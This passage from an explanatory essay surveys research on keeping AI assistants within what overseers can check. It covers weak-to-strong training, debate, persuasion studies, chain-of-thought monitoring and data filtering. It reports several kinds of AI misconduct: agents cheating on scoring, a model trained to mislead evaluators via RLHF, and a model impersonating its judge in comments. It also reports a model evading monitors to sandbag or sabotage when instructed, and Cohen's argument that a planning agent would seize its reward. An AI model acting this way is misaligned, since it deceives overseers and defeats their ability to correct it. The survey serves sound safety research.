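*Automated alignment researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a much larger gain with small open-weight models. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder (2026) reports that the gains vanished in production, and Anthropic acknowledges in its technical account that the copies found unexpected ways to cheat on the scoring.

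The agents could also submit their ideas to a server that measured the student's real accuracy. An overseer has no such server when nobody can grade its assistant's work, so it can't tell which method is working. The teachers' mistakes were honest, and the students had no reason to exploit them. The results are therefore better evidence about whether a weak overseer can train a capable assistant than about whether it could catch a dishonest one.

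### Training on a judge's approval

Training can reward a model for exploiting its judge's mistakes even if nobody tells it to do so. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this taught a model to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong.

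For comparison, they also rewarded a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Its work became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators marked the answers "unsure". An overseer can doubt correct work as well as approve incorrect work, which is one argument for also training assistants to give answers that people can follow.

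AI judges can also fail when the model they check becomes more capable than they are. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The Flash model started out slightly less accurate than the judge but soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, even as the judge's scores for it kept rising.

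The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the model learned to fool it sooner.

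Apparent evidence that checking fails faster when the ability gap between assistant and overseer is wider may only show that a weaker judge is easier to fool, whatever the ability of the model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by pairing two small models with judges of various sizes on school mathematics problems. The smaller model began with 33% accuracy. After training with a weak judge, its accuracy fell to 9%, but the judge accepted nearly all its answers. With a much stronger judge, its accuracy stayed at 33%.

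The larger of the two models gave one of the answers that fooled this stronger judge. The problem was to add up how many pictures three children had drawn. The model correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

How long a judge lasts may depend on its own ability as well as its lead over the model. In two of Wang's comparisons, the judge with the bigger lead failed sooner. In one, it failed 3.5 times sooner, apparently because it was the less capable of the two judges. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the judge's own ability from the gap, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. Still, the same margin *m* in the formula *a* ≤ *o* + *m* might be safe for a skilled overseer but too wide for an unskilled one.

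### Debates before a weaker judge

A judge may do better if a second AI points out flaws in the first one's answer. Two studies from 2024 tested such debates and got different results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues found debate helped judges who couldn't see the text a question was about, because the debaters quoted evidence from it. An earlier study led by Kenton found weaker effects or none when the judge could see everything.

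Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and in the debate condition another copy of the same model criticised or endorsed it. The judge decided whether the answer was right. The last column below gives the percentage-point change in the judge's score when a critic was added. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

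| Task | Stronger model (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, within chance |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, within chance |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
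| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The size of the gap didn't determine whether debate worked. The critic helped a lot in the two pairings with the widest gaps, but how much it helped differed greatly between the first two rows, where the gaps are almost the same. Elasky and colleagues found that debate needed a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims for itself. The gpt-oss judge largely stopped checking once it had a critic. Among its correct verdicts, the share that showed any independent checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the pairings with the widest gaps also had the most capable models.

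Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate was also useful during training. With a critic, their model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a ceiling of 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But they had to limit the length of the criticisms, because without a limit the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the answer was right.

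### Persuasion and hidden reasoning in 2026

An assistant may also argue better than its human overseers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, a person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

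The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people donated part of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI increased donations over a neutral chat by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

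The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error under two points. Checkable factual claims also fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

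Limiting the AI to human ability thus removed its advantage, but people's ratings of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The limit was based on what rival persuaders could do, not on what the audience could check. People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

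Unlike overseers, though, these people weren't asked to find errors and had little reason to look anything up. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those surveyed again 5 to 10 months later. That wouldn't help an overseer who approves a dangerous action on the spot, but it might help one who can wait before deciding.

Overseers can look for signs of misbehaviour in an assistant's reasoning as well as in its answers. Before they answer, many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a *chain of thought*, which developers use other AI systems to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) said that this monitoring worked less well for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers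 told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from such instructed tests. It found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is somewhat less reassuring if Astra has also become harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's technical report as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

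Checking may also fail for reasons other than greater ability. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried mainly about the precedent for other companies, and not that the design had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. But if design does play a part, an overseer could lose the ability to check an assistant that is no more capable than the last one, and a limit on abilities wouldn't prevent that.

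### From a success rate to a limit

To choose a limit, an overseer first has to decide how often checking must succeed. Under the Elo formula, a Guard needs a lead of about 380 points to win 90% of the time, 800 points for 99% and 1,200 points for 99.9%, so each tenfold reduction in failures requires about 400 more points. If *a* and *o* are the two sides' ratings at the game, an overseer who needs 99% success has to set the margin *m* at about −800.

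That lead is in the skills the game requires. The overseer may get much of it from the task itself, as with a sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve. In a task that gives the overseer no such advantage, the assistant would have to be much weaker.

The required success rate also depends on how often the overseer has to check and how much damage one failure would do. An overseer that succeeds in 99% of checks has an even chance of failing at least once in 69 checks. That may be fine for catching spelling mistakes in a report, but not for catching attempts to copy the assistant's weights to an outside computer.

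These experiments don't establish the right margin for such a task, because the games and quizzes have answer keys and a reviewer of a million lines of new code has none. A Houdini is also trying to win, whereas an ordinary assistant may make only honest mistakes, so a limit based on the games could be stricter than necessary. A company could get a more relevant figure by planting known faults in an assistant's work and counting how many its reviewers find. That figure could still be too optimistic, because the people planting the faults might not think of the ones a more capable assistant would make.

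## Which abilities do designers propose to limit?

Even with a reliable figure for the margin, a designer would have to decide which abilities it applies to. Some proposals limit an AI to human level in everything, while others limit a single skill, such as understanding people. Many of them concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and rely more on argument than on working examples.

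### Human level in everything

In their proposal for "artificial stupidity", Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe what it would take to keep an AGI no more capable than an average person, starting with its hardware.

For storage, they cite Turing's remark that 10 million binary digits (a little over a megabyte) was a practicable capacity, and treat that as enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation. They call anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the machine could then store nearly all of English Wikipedia. They estimate that a brain may hold thousands of times more than that, but think an AGI might store information much more compactly.

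Judging by language models, storage seems to be a poor measure of ability. A model's weights usually take up two bytes each, so a 10-gigabyte limit would allow about 5 billion of them. Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge in the debate experiments, has about 4 billion and would fit within that limit, although it can answer questions on more subjects than most people can. No useful assistant would fit within one megabyte.

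Their other hardware limits concern speed and working memory:

- Memory access. The machine gets a long-term memory and a very small short-term one, which holds only two or three pointers to items in the first. People can keep about seven items in mind. The machine should also retrieve data more slowly than people do, although Trazzi and Yampolskiy say it is hard to estimate how fast that is.
- Processing. The machine pauses before it responds. A brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image, so the machine should too. For decisions they borrow Hick's law, by which the time a person needs rises in proportion to the entropy of the options. Sixteen equally likely options carry four bits of entropy and two options carry one, so the first choice would take four times as long.
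- Computing. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, ten million times slower than an ordinary processor's clock. But the brain does a vast number of things at once, so a chip slowed to match might not manage general intelligence at all. A cap on operations per second isn't enough either, since an AGI could use better methods than evolution found.

A machine held to human speed might still have better ideas than any human, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy add limits in software. They say that the AGI must not rewrite its own code and that its designers should give it some human biases, and they list 14. The planning fallacy, which makes people underestimate what a plan will take, would stop the AGI from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness, the habit of using things only for their usual purpose, would keep it from hacking. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate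 how closely people are watching it, so it would behave the same with and without supervision.

They warn that some of these biases can make behaviour irrational. The planning fallacy, a form of overconfidence, could be dangerous for this reason. The incompetent vizier stays loyal because he knows that he can't tell a good plot from a bad one, but a vizier with the planning fallacy would think a plot was easy and join it. An AGI with this bias might attempt more takeovers and also fail at more of them.

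Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit four limitations:

1. The design assumes that the first AGI will use neural networks to emulate a human brain.
2. It may be very hard to stop an AGI from improving itself, and doing so may even conflict with keeping it open to correction.
3. A system under such heavy constraints may not be able to show general intelligence at all.
4. Nobody could build a safe superintelligence from this design.

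The fourth matters little to someone who only wants an assistant that its overseer can follow. The first matters more than it did in 2018, because today's assistants are neural networks that don't copy the layout of a brain, and limits taken from biology don't fit them well.

The standard is also based on an average person rather than the particular overseer. An assistant at that level might still be too capable for a tired reviewer to oversee on an unfamiliar subject, while a team of experts might safely use a much more capable one.

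### Understanding people

In *Limited AGI* (2017), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the task instead. An AI that only does jobs of limited scope may need only limited abilities, and designers can leave out the rest. He thinks an AI that never searches for dangerous options, such as ways to manipulate its programmers, is safer than one that searches for them and, its designers hope, rejects them.

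He calls one such limit *behaviorism*, after the school of psychology that avoided talk of people's inner lives. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI that doesn't model minds in more detail than an approved list of models allows. Such an AI might understand metals and engines extremely well and still model people as little more than things that respond to stimuli.

Arbital gives four reasons to limit an AI's ability to model minds. An AI that can't model its programmers in depth would find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. One that can't model AI minds would have more trouble improving itself. Some developers limit help with AI research partly because of the same worry about self-improvement. The limit would also keep the AI from reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, and it would prevent "mindcrime", in which an AI simulates a person in such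 detail that the simulation is itself someone who can suffer.

The main difficulty is recognising when the AI is modelling a person. Traffic, prices and the wording of a letter all depend on what people think, so a model of any of them could turn into a model of minds. Arbital considers having human monitors approve each new subject before the AI may think about it, but points out that an AI might start on a new subject every second, which would require 86,400 approvals a day.

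The limit would also make an assistant much less useful, because an assistant has to model its user's mind to work out what the user means. Commenting on the article, Paul Christiano, who designed the training plan described earlier, said it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the limit would help much. He argued that if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

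Christiano's second point seems right about an AI with hostile aims, but an assistant without them can still mislead people because training rewarded it for winning their approval. Less drastic measures exist for that problem. In the persuasion experiments, making the AI match the debaters' length and speed removed its advantage over them without reducing its understanding of people.

### Planning far ahead

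*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on long-term planning. It proposes that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The paper defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period.

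Cohen's reason comes from reinforcement learning. He describes an agent that meets four conditions:

1. It forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
2. It acts rationally when it is uncertain, and so gathers information that is worth the cost.
3. It can't rule out in advance that taking over the source of its reward would count as success.
4. It can test that idea cheaply.

Cohen argues that if such an agent also has a way to seize control, it will probably do so, set its own reward to the maximum, and keep using resources to make interruption less likely. It never has a reason to stop, because the chance of interruption never reaches zero. The length of the plan matters because an agent that cares only about the next few minutes gains nothing from doing this.

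Cohen argues that testing can't settle whether a particular agent is dangerous. A tester who gives the agent a real chance to escape may lose control of it, while a fake chance works only if the agent is fooled. An agent that can recognise the test will behave well until it is over. Even years of good results with agents that don't notice the test wouldn't show how the first one that does notice would behave afterwards. He also doubts that chains of AI overseers would help, since a powerful agent can offer the overseers more reward than people can.

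Cohen sets the threshold at the ability to escape human control, which he notes depends on the world the agent is in. Better defences raise the level of ability needed to escape. His limit is therefore relative to the overseers, although he proposes it as a law rather than a product setting.

Cohen names two kinds of system that might do useful work within the limit. One is an agent that talks to a person in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it gets before the door opens. It may understand the outside world well, but it has no reason to influence it. Cohen admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for much of the economy. The other is an AI that imitates people. A good imitation would act much like a person, so a chain of them would be something like an ordinary organisation.

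He called the chatbots of 2024 hybrids that got their strength from imitating human text and were only weakly shaped by reinforcement learning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more, partly so that assistants can finish long tasks like the Bun rewrite.

A law would also need a measure of capability, and Cohen suggests using proxies. The usual proxy is the amount of computation used in training. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues that this measure misses agents whose planning ability comes mainly from computation during a task. It recommends regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Those sequences would be easier to observe, but regulating them would restrict an agent's behavior without limiting its abilities.

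### Having goals at all

Such a ban left open what developers should build instead. In *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching probabilities to the answers to avoid overstating their certainty.

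A system of this kind could be far better than its overseers at science, but it has no goal that deceiving them would serve. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough.

But someone can restore the missing agency by asking the system which next step is most likely to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A short program could repeat this continuously. The design therefore protects an overseer who controls how people use the system, but does much less if anyone can download it. It also gives up much of what customers now pay for, an assistant that does the job rather than just advising on it.

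### One job at a time

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes limiting breadth. He describes many AI services that each do one kind of task, along with services that develop new ones, instead of one AI that can do everything. Together, the services could do as wide a range of tasks as an AGI. A translation service could be better than any human translator and still threaten no one, because it only translates. In the terms used earlier, *a* may far exceed *o* within the task as long as it stays low everywhere else.

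Drexler lists ways to keep each service narrow without understanding its inner workings:

- give it only the information that its task needs;
- compress it into a smaller model, which has less room for other knowledge;
- restore it to a saved state after each job, so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge;
- train it on a focused set of exercises;
- reward efficiency, so that it has no resources to spare for anything else.

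Separate services are also easier to oversee, since people can test each one alone and watch which others it calls on. Drexler gives the example of a system that organises food production. It would naturally call on services for cooking and delivery, but a request for help making nerve poisons to put in food should set off a warning.

He acknowledged that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that several services working together might start to behave like an agent, and that somebody could use the services to build the AGI they were meant to replace. He expected demand for AGI agents to be weak because services could do the same work. Companies have mostly built general systems instead, and a typical assistant in 2026 is one model that translates, writes software and answers questions about chemistry.

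### Combinations of abilities

The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he describes AGI as the overlap of the three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in its field but has no autonomy or generality. A robot lawnmower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. A self-driving car that outdrove every human would be autonomous and intelligent, but it would still pose little risk of escaping human control because it could only drive.

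A designer can therefore choose which property to limit. Confining an assistant to a closed computer environment limits its autonomy, unlearning limits its generality, and using a weaker model for simple jobs limits its intelligence. The last option sacrifices little, because requests often don't need the best model available. But users combine systems, and a general agent that calls on AlphaFold has more of all three properties than either system alone. Several harmless requests can also add up to a harmful one.

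Some safety researchers propose a more detailed version that they call Bounded AI. The designer looks for a mix of abilities strong enough to be valuable but too weak, in the right places, for the system to get out of control. The less certain the designer is of those bounds, the easier the system must be to interrupt. The approach requires a good understanding of the field in which the AI will work. It rules out, for example, handing over AI safety research as a whole, but not the parts that people can check.

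Bounded AI is least useful when the skill a task requires can also cause harm. For example, a system good enough at psychotherapy to change how patients think could also change how its overseers think.

Microsoft has adopted similar language. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who led its AI division, announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence. He meant systems that are far better than people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but have limited scope and autonomy. He asked how anyone could contain, let alone align, a system meant to keep getting smarter than people.

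This statement of aims doesn't set a level for any ability. One of his intended products, an AI companion for everyone, also seems to need broad knowledge and a good understanding of people, both of which other designers would limit.

### Can designers separate one ability from the rest?

Yudkowsky raised the main objection to these proposals, including his own. He wrote that an AGI thinks about cars and planes with the same general machinery, rather than a separate handmade module for each, so nobody can set the two abilities at different levels. If designers remove what it knows about planes, it may work much of it out again from physics and what it knows about cars.

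He adds that more ability is useful for almost any goal. A system with a goal therefore has a reason to recover any ability its designers removed. The designers have to prevent this everywhere it might happen. For example, an assistant with no training in hacking but with access to the web could read a manual.

The objection applies most strongly to behaviorism. To write clear instructions, an assistant has to predict what a reader will misunderstand, and the same skill lets it predict what would mislead them. Arbital's answer is to build the AI from algorithms that people understand, one approved subject at a time. That may answer the objection for the kind of AI Arbital describes, but it doesn't help with a language model, which learns from the start by predicting what people will write.

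Long plans are also hard to rule out, because they consist of short ones. An assistant that can plan only a day ahead can leave itself a note for tomorrow. Cohen's proposal partly avoids this problem because it restricts what developers train an agent to pursue, not its skills. His agent in the sealed room may know how to plan for decades but has no reason to. This limit works only as well as the training, however. Cohen also concedes that an AI that imitates people may be more capable than its behaviour shows, and that further training might bring this out. Scientist AI has much the same weakness, because it has the knowledge an agent would need.

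Drexler has the best reply. He proposes building narrow systems and connecting them, rather than dividing up a general one, so there is nothing to separate. A system can output only information it was given or can infer, and inference has limits. Nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from physics alone. Systems will also reliably lack skills far from their tasks, so one trained for vision won't be able to prove theorems.

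This works for AlphaFold, but less well for an assistant trained on a large part of the internet, where text on almost any subject contains hints about others. A developer can still leave chosen subjects out of the training data, and experiments have tested how much of the missing knowledge comes back.

Supporters of Bounded AI point out that real abilities are uneven. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 model could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't reliably play noughts and crosses, and people with dyslexia can be brilliant at other things. These examples show that one ability can be strong while another is weak, but not that a developer can choose which ones are weak. A weakness that nobody planned may also disappear in the next model.

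Trazzi and Yampolskiy's hardware limits escape the objection almost entirely, since they hold everything down together, but for the same reason they sacrifice the most. Yudkowsky himself doesn't conclude that limits are hopeless. He says that designers need to understand a system well enough to know which of its abilities separate naturally. The answer probably differs from one ability to the next, and so does the work that an overseer would have to do without:

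| What the designer limits | Main reason | Legitimate work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, memory and general ability | People can keep up with the system and outthink it | Fast searches, large calculations, and anything else machines do better than people |
| Detailed models of people | The AI is less able to manipulate its overseers | Teaching, counselling, negotiating, and guessing what a vague request means |
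| Long-range planning | The AI has less reason to escape control or hide its aims | Running a project, a business or a long piece of research |
| Goals and independent action | The AI has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone | Finishing a task without a person to carry out each step |
| Breadth | Skill in one task gives the AI no power elsewhere | Work that draws on several fields at once |

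## Can a model be kept from learning one ability while it learns the rest?

Yudkowsky objected that a general system will work out for itself whatever its designers removed. Researchers can test this by training one model on a full set of text and another on the same text without one subject, then comparing them. They have also tried training a model on the subject while confining that knowledge to weights they can delete. AI companies have left some kinds of practice out of the later stages of training. Almost all of this work aims to prevent misuse, so an overseer has to ask whether each result would also help with supervision.

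### Dropping documents

The most thorough public experiment on data filtering comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning specialist biology of the kind that a maker of biological weapons would need. The facts they tested are harmless in themselves and stand in for dangerous ones. Their filter had two stages:

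1. A program searched every document for about 6,000 specialist terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, and about 90% of documents did.
2. A small classifier read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter dropped those that scored above a threshold.

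The first stage is only a text search, so the whole process added less than 1% to the training computation. The second stage keeps harmless documents from being removed, such as a news story that happens to mention pathogens.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For the "strong filter", they skipped the classifier and dropped everything the search had flagged, which was 8 to 9% of documents. For the "weak filter", they did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the final part, where the data contained more science. The scores below come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the models. Every question has four answer choices, so guessing would score 25%.

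| Training data | Biothreat questions, all answers shown | Biothreat questions, each answer rated alone | General knowledge (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to roughly the level of guessing when they had to rate each answer alone, and it removed little of their general knowledge. Showing all the answers lets a model compare them and guess from their wording. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, but some clues probably remain.

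These were weak models by the standards of 2026. They couldn't hold a conversation or follow instructions, and the questions tested what they remembered rather than what they could do.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers over 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. The team also retrained an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of a subject. That protection soon failed, even when the retraining text was ordinary Wikipedia articles with no specialized biology.

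In a blog post about its paper *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI claims resistance to retraining, not immunity. Enough good data would restore the knowledge. That data may be hard to get, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection of papers and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

The filter's main weakness is that a model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance when answering from memory, but with the abstract in the prompt they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking helped here, because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up. No combination of defences withstood both retraining and an abstract in the prompt.

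Filtering does little to stop a stranger who runs the model with a search tool, because the model could look up much of what the filter removed. It is more useful to an overseer, who can often decide which documents an assistant may open. Searches, unlike recall from memory, also leave a record that the overseer can inspect. EleutherAI similarly suggests that companies could connect a filtered model to a sensitive library only when it is working for trusted users.

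Filtering also seems to work better for some abilities than for others. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, filtering would probably work poorly for persuasion, which worries overseers more than virology does. To exclude persuasion, a developer would have to remove advertisements, speeches, most novels and much ordinary email.

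### Dropping single words

Documents rarely keep to one subject. An article about water-saving farms may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a filter must either drop the whole article or let the sentence through. A model can learn an ability from many such fragments. Developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on English web pages and found that it had learned some basic French from phrases quoted on those pages.

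Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in three steps:

1. They labelled the tokens in a sample of text as medical or not. For this they used a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short description, and picked out 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one.
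2. They trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels cheaply. It looks at the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing.
3. They ran the classifier over all the training text. In one version they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder. In another the model could read them, but training didn't reward it for predicting them.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about a thirtieth of the usual amount after document filtering and less than a seven-thousandth after they replaced the medical tokens. Both methods worked better on larger models. The second figure means that the model predicted medical text as poorly as one that had barely started training, not that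 it was 7,000 times worse at medicine.

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They kept their scores in unrelated subjects, though token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. Rathi and Radford cite two earlier studies, *Deep Ignorance* and a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence that filtering whole documents suppresses knowledge related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

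The filtered models still answered medical questions. One reply stated that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another, quite fluent, suggested that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. The models had lost knowledge without becoming less confident, which is the danger discussed earlier with the off-switch game.

Further training can reduce this danger. Rathi and Radford trained the models on examples of declining medical questions and answering others, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with placeholders declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered the rest. The model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily tell the kinds of text it has trained on from the kinds it hasn't. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine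 from another, so a developer couldn't easily give them different rules for neurology and infectious diseases.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford deliberately added more errors, even a few made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can set it to drop any doubtful text and train a larger model to make up for the loss, but the model then does somewhat worse at everything.

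The labels also came from models far more capable than the ones in training. A developer building the most capable model so far has no more capable model to label its data, much like an overseer whose assistant has become more capable than they are. Rathi and Radford add that very large models might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

Rathi and Radford's most interesting suggestion for an overseer is to filter out text about how developers test and monitor AI systems, including descriptions of honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. The comparison with dictators and their viziers supports this kind of limit. The knowledge is also contained in a fairly small body of papers and posts, which makes it more like virology than persuasion. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to this case but didn't test it. An assistant that works on its developer's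 own software may come across the monitoring code anyway, and the experiment with abstracts suggests that it could use what it read.

### Giving a subject its own weights

Developers who use knowledge localisation assume that some labels will be wrong. For each training example, a program calculates how to adjust every weight in the model, a set of changes called the gradient. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) proposes blocking some of these changes depending on what the example is about, so that knowledge of different subjects ends up in different parts of the model.

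Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it works like this:

1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer of the model for biology. Shilov and colleagues reserved 2 to 3% of the units.
2. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, the program changes only the reserved weights.
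3. When it trains on an article that is confidently labelled as something else, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
4. When the label is uncertain, the program trains the whole model as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Mislabelled articles do less harm here than under filtering. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it as it would from any other. In a masked model, the reserved weights already contribute much of the model's ability to predict biology, so a missed article also changes mostly those weights, which the developer deletes at the end. Shilov and colleagues measured the changes and found that unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject did mostly alter the reserved weights, even though nothing forced them to.

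To test how much gets through, they trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled on purpose. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. Filtering would have let all of it through. Among models of 8 million to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less, which is encouraging for a method meant for much larger models.

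Shilov and colleagues used a 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model to compare masking with a narrow filter, which dropped biology articles, and a broad one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but it retained more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the broadly filtered one. It also needed about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same standard on other topics.

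It also held up about as well as filtering when the team tried to teach the biology back:

| Method | Biology text needed to regain the lost ground |
|---|---|
| Unlearning, applied to a finished model | 13 million tokens |
| Narrow filter | 85 million tokens |
| Broad filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Both models were tiny. Models of that size can't do anything dangerous enough to test, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They expect masking to be weak, as filtering is, when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt.

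Unlike filtering, masking produces two models from one training run, the full one before the deletion and the reduced one after it. A company could give the full model to a team of biologists who can judge its work, and the reduced one to everybody else. That comes closer to an overseer-relative limit than most of what companies do now, but it is still crude. In the formula *a* ≤ *o* + *m*, both filtering and masking push *a* towards zero in the chosen subject. None of these experiments set the limit according to the overseer's ability, for example by holding a model to the level of a second-year medical student because its overseer is a nurse. A near-zero limit keeps a novice overseer safe, but a skilled one loses a lot of work that they could have checked.

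A developer can raise the limit later by training a filtered model on the missing text. Rathi and Radford found that this restores much of the knowledge early in the added training, so it would cost a developer far less than starting again. The developer could therefore raise the limit in occasional large steps as the overseers improve.

### Leaving out practice

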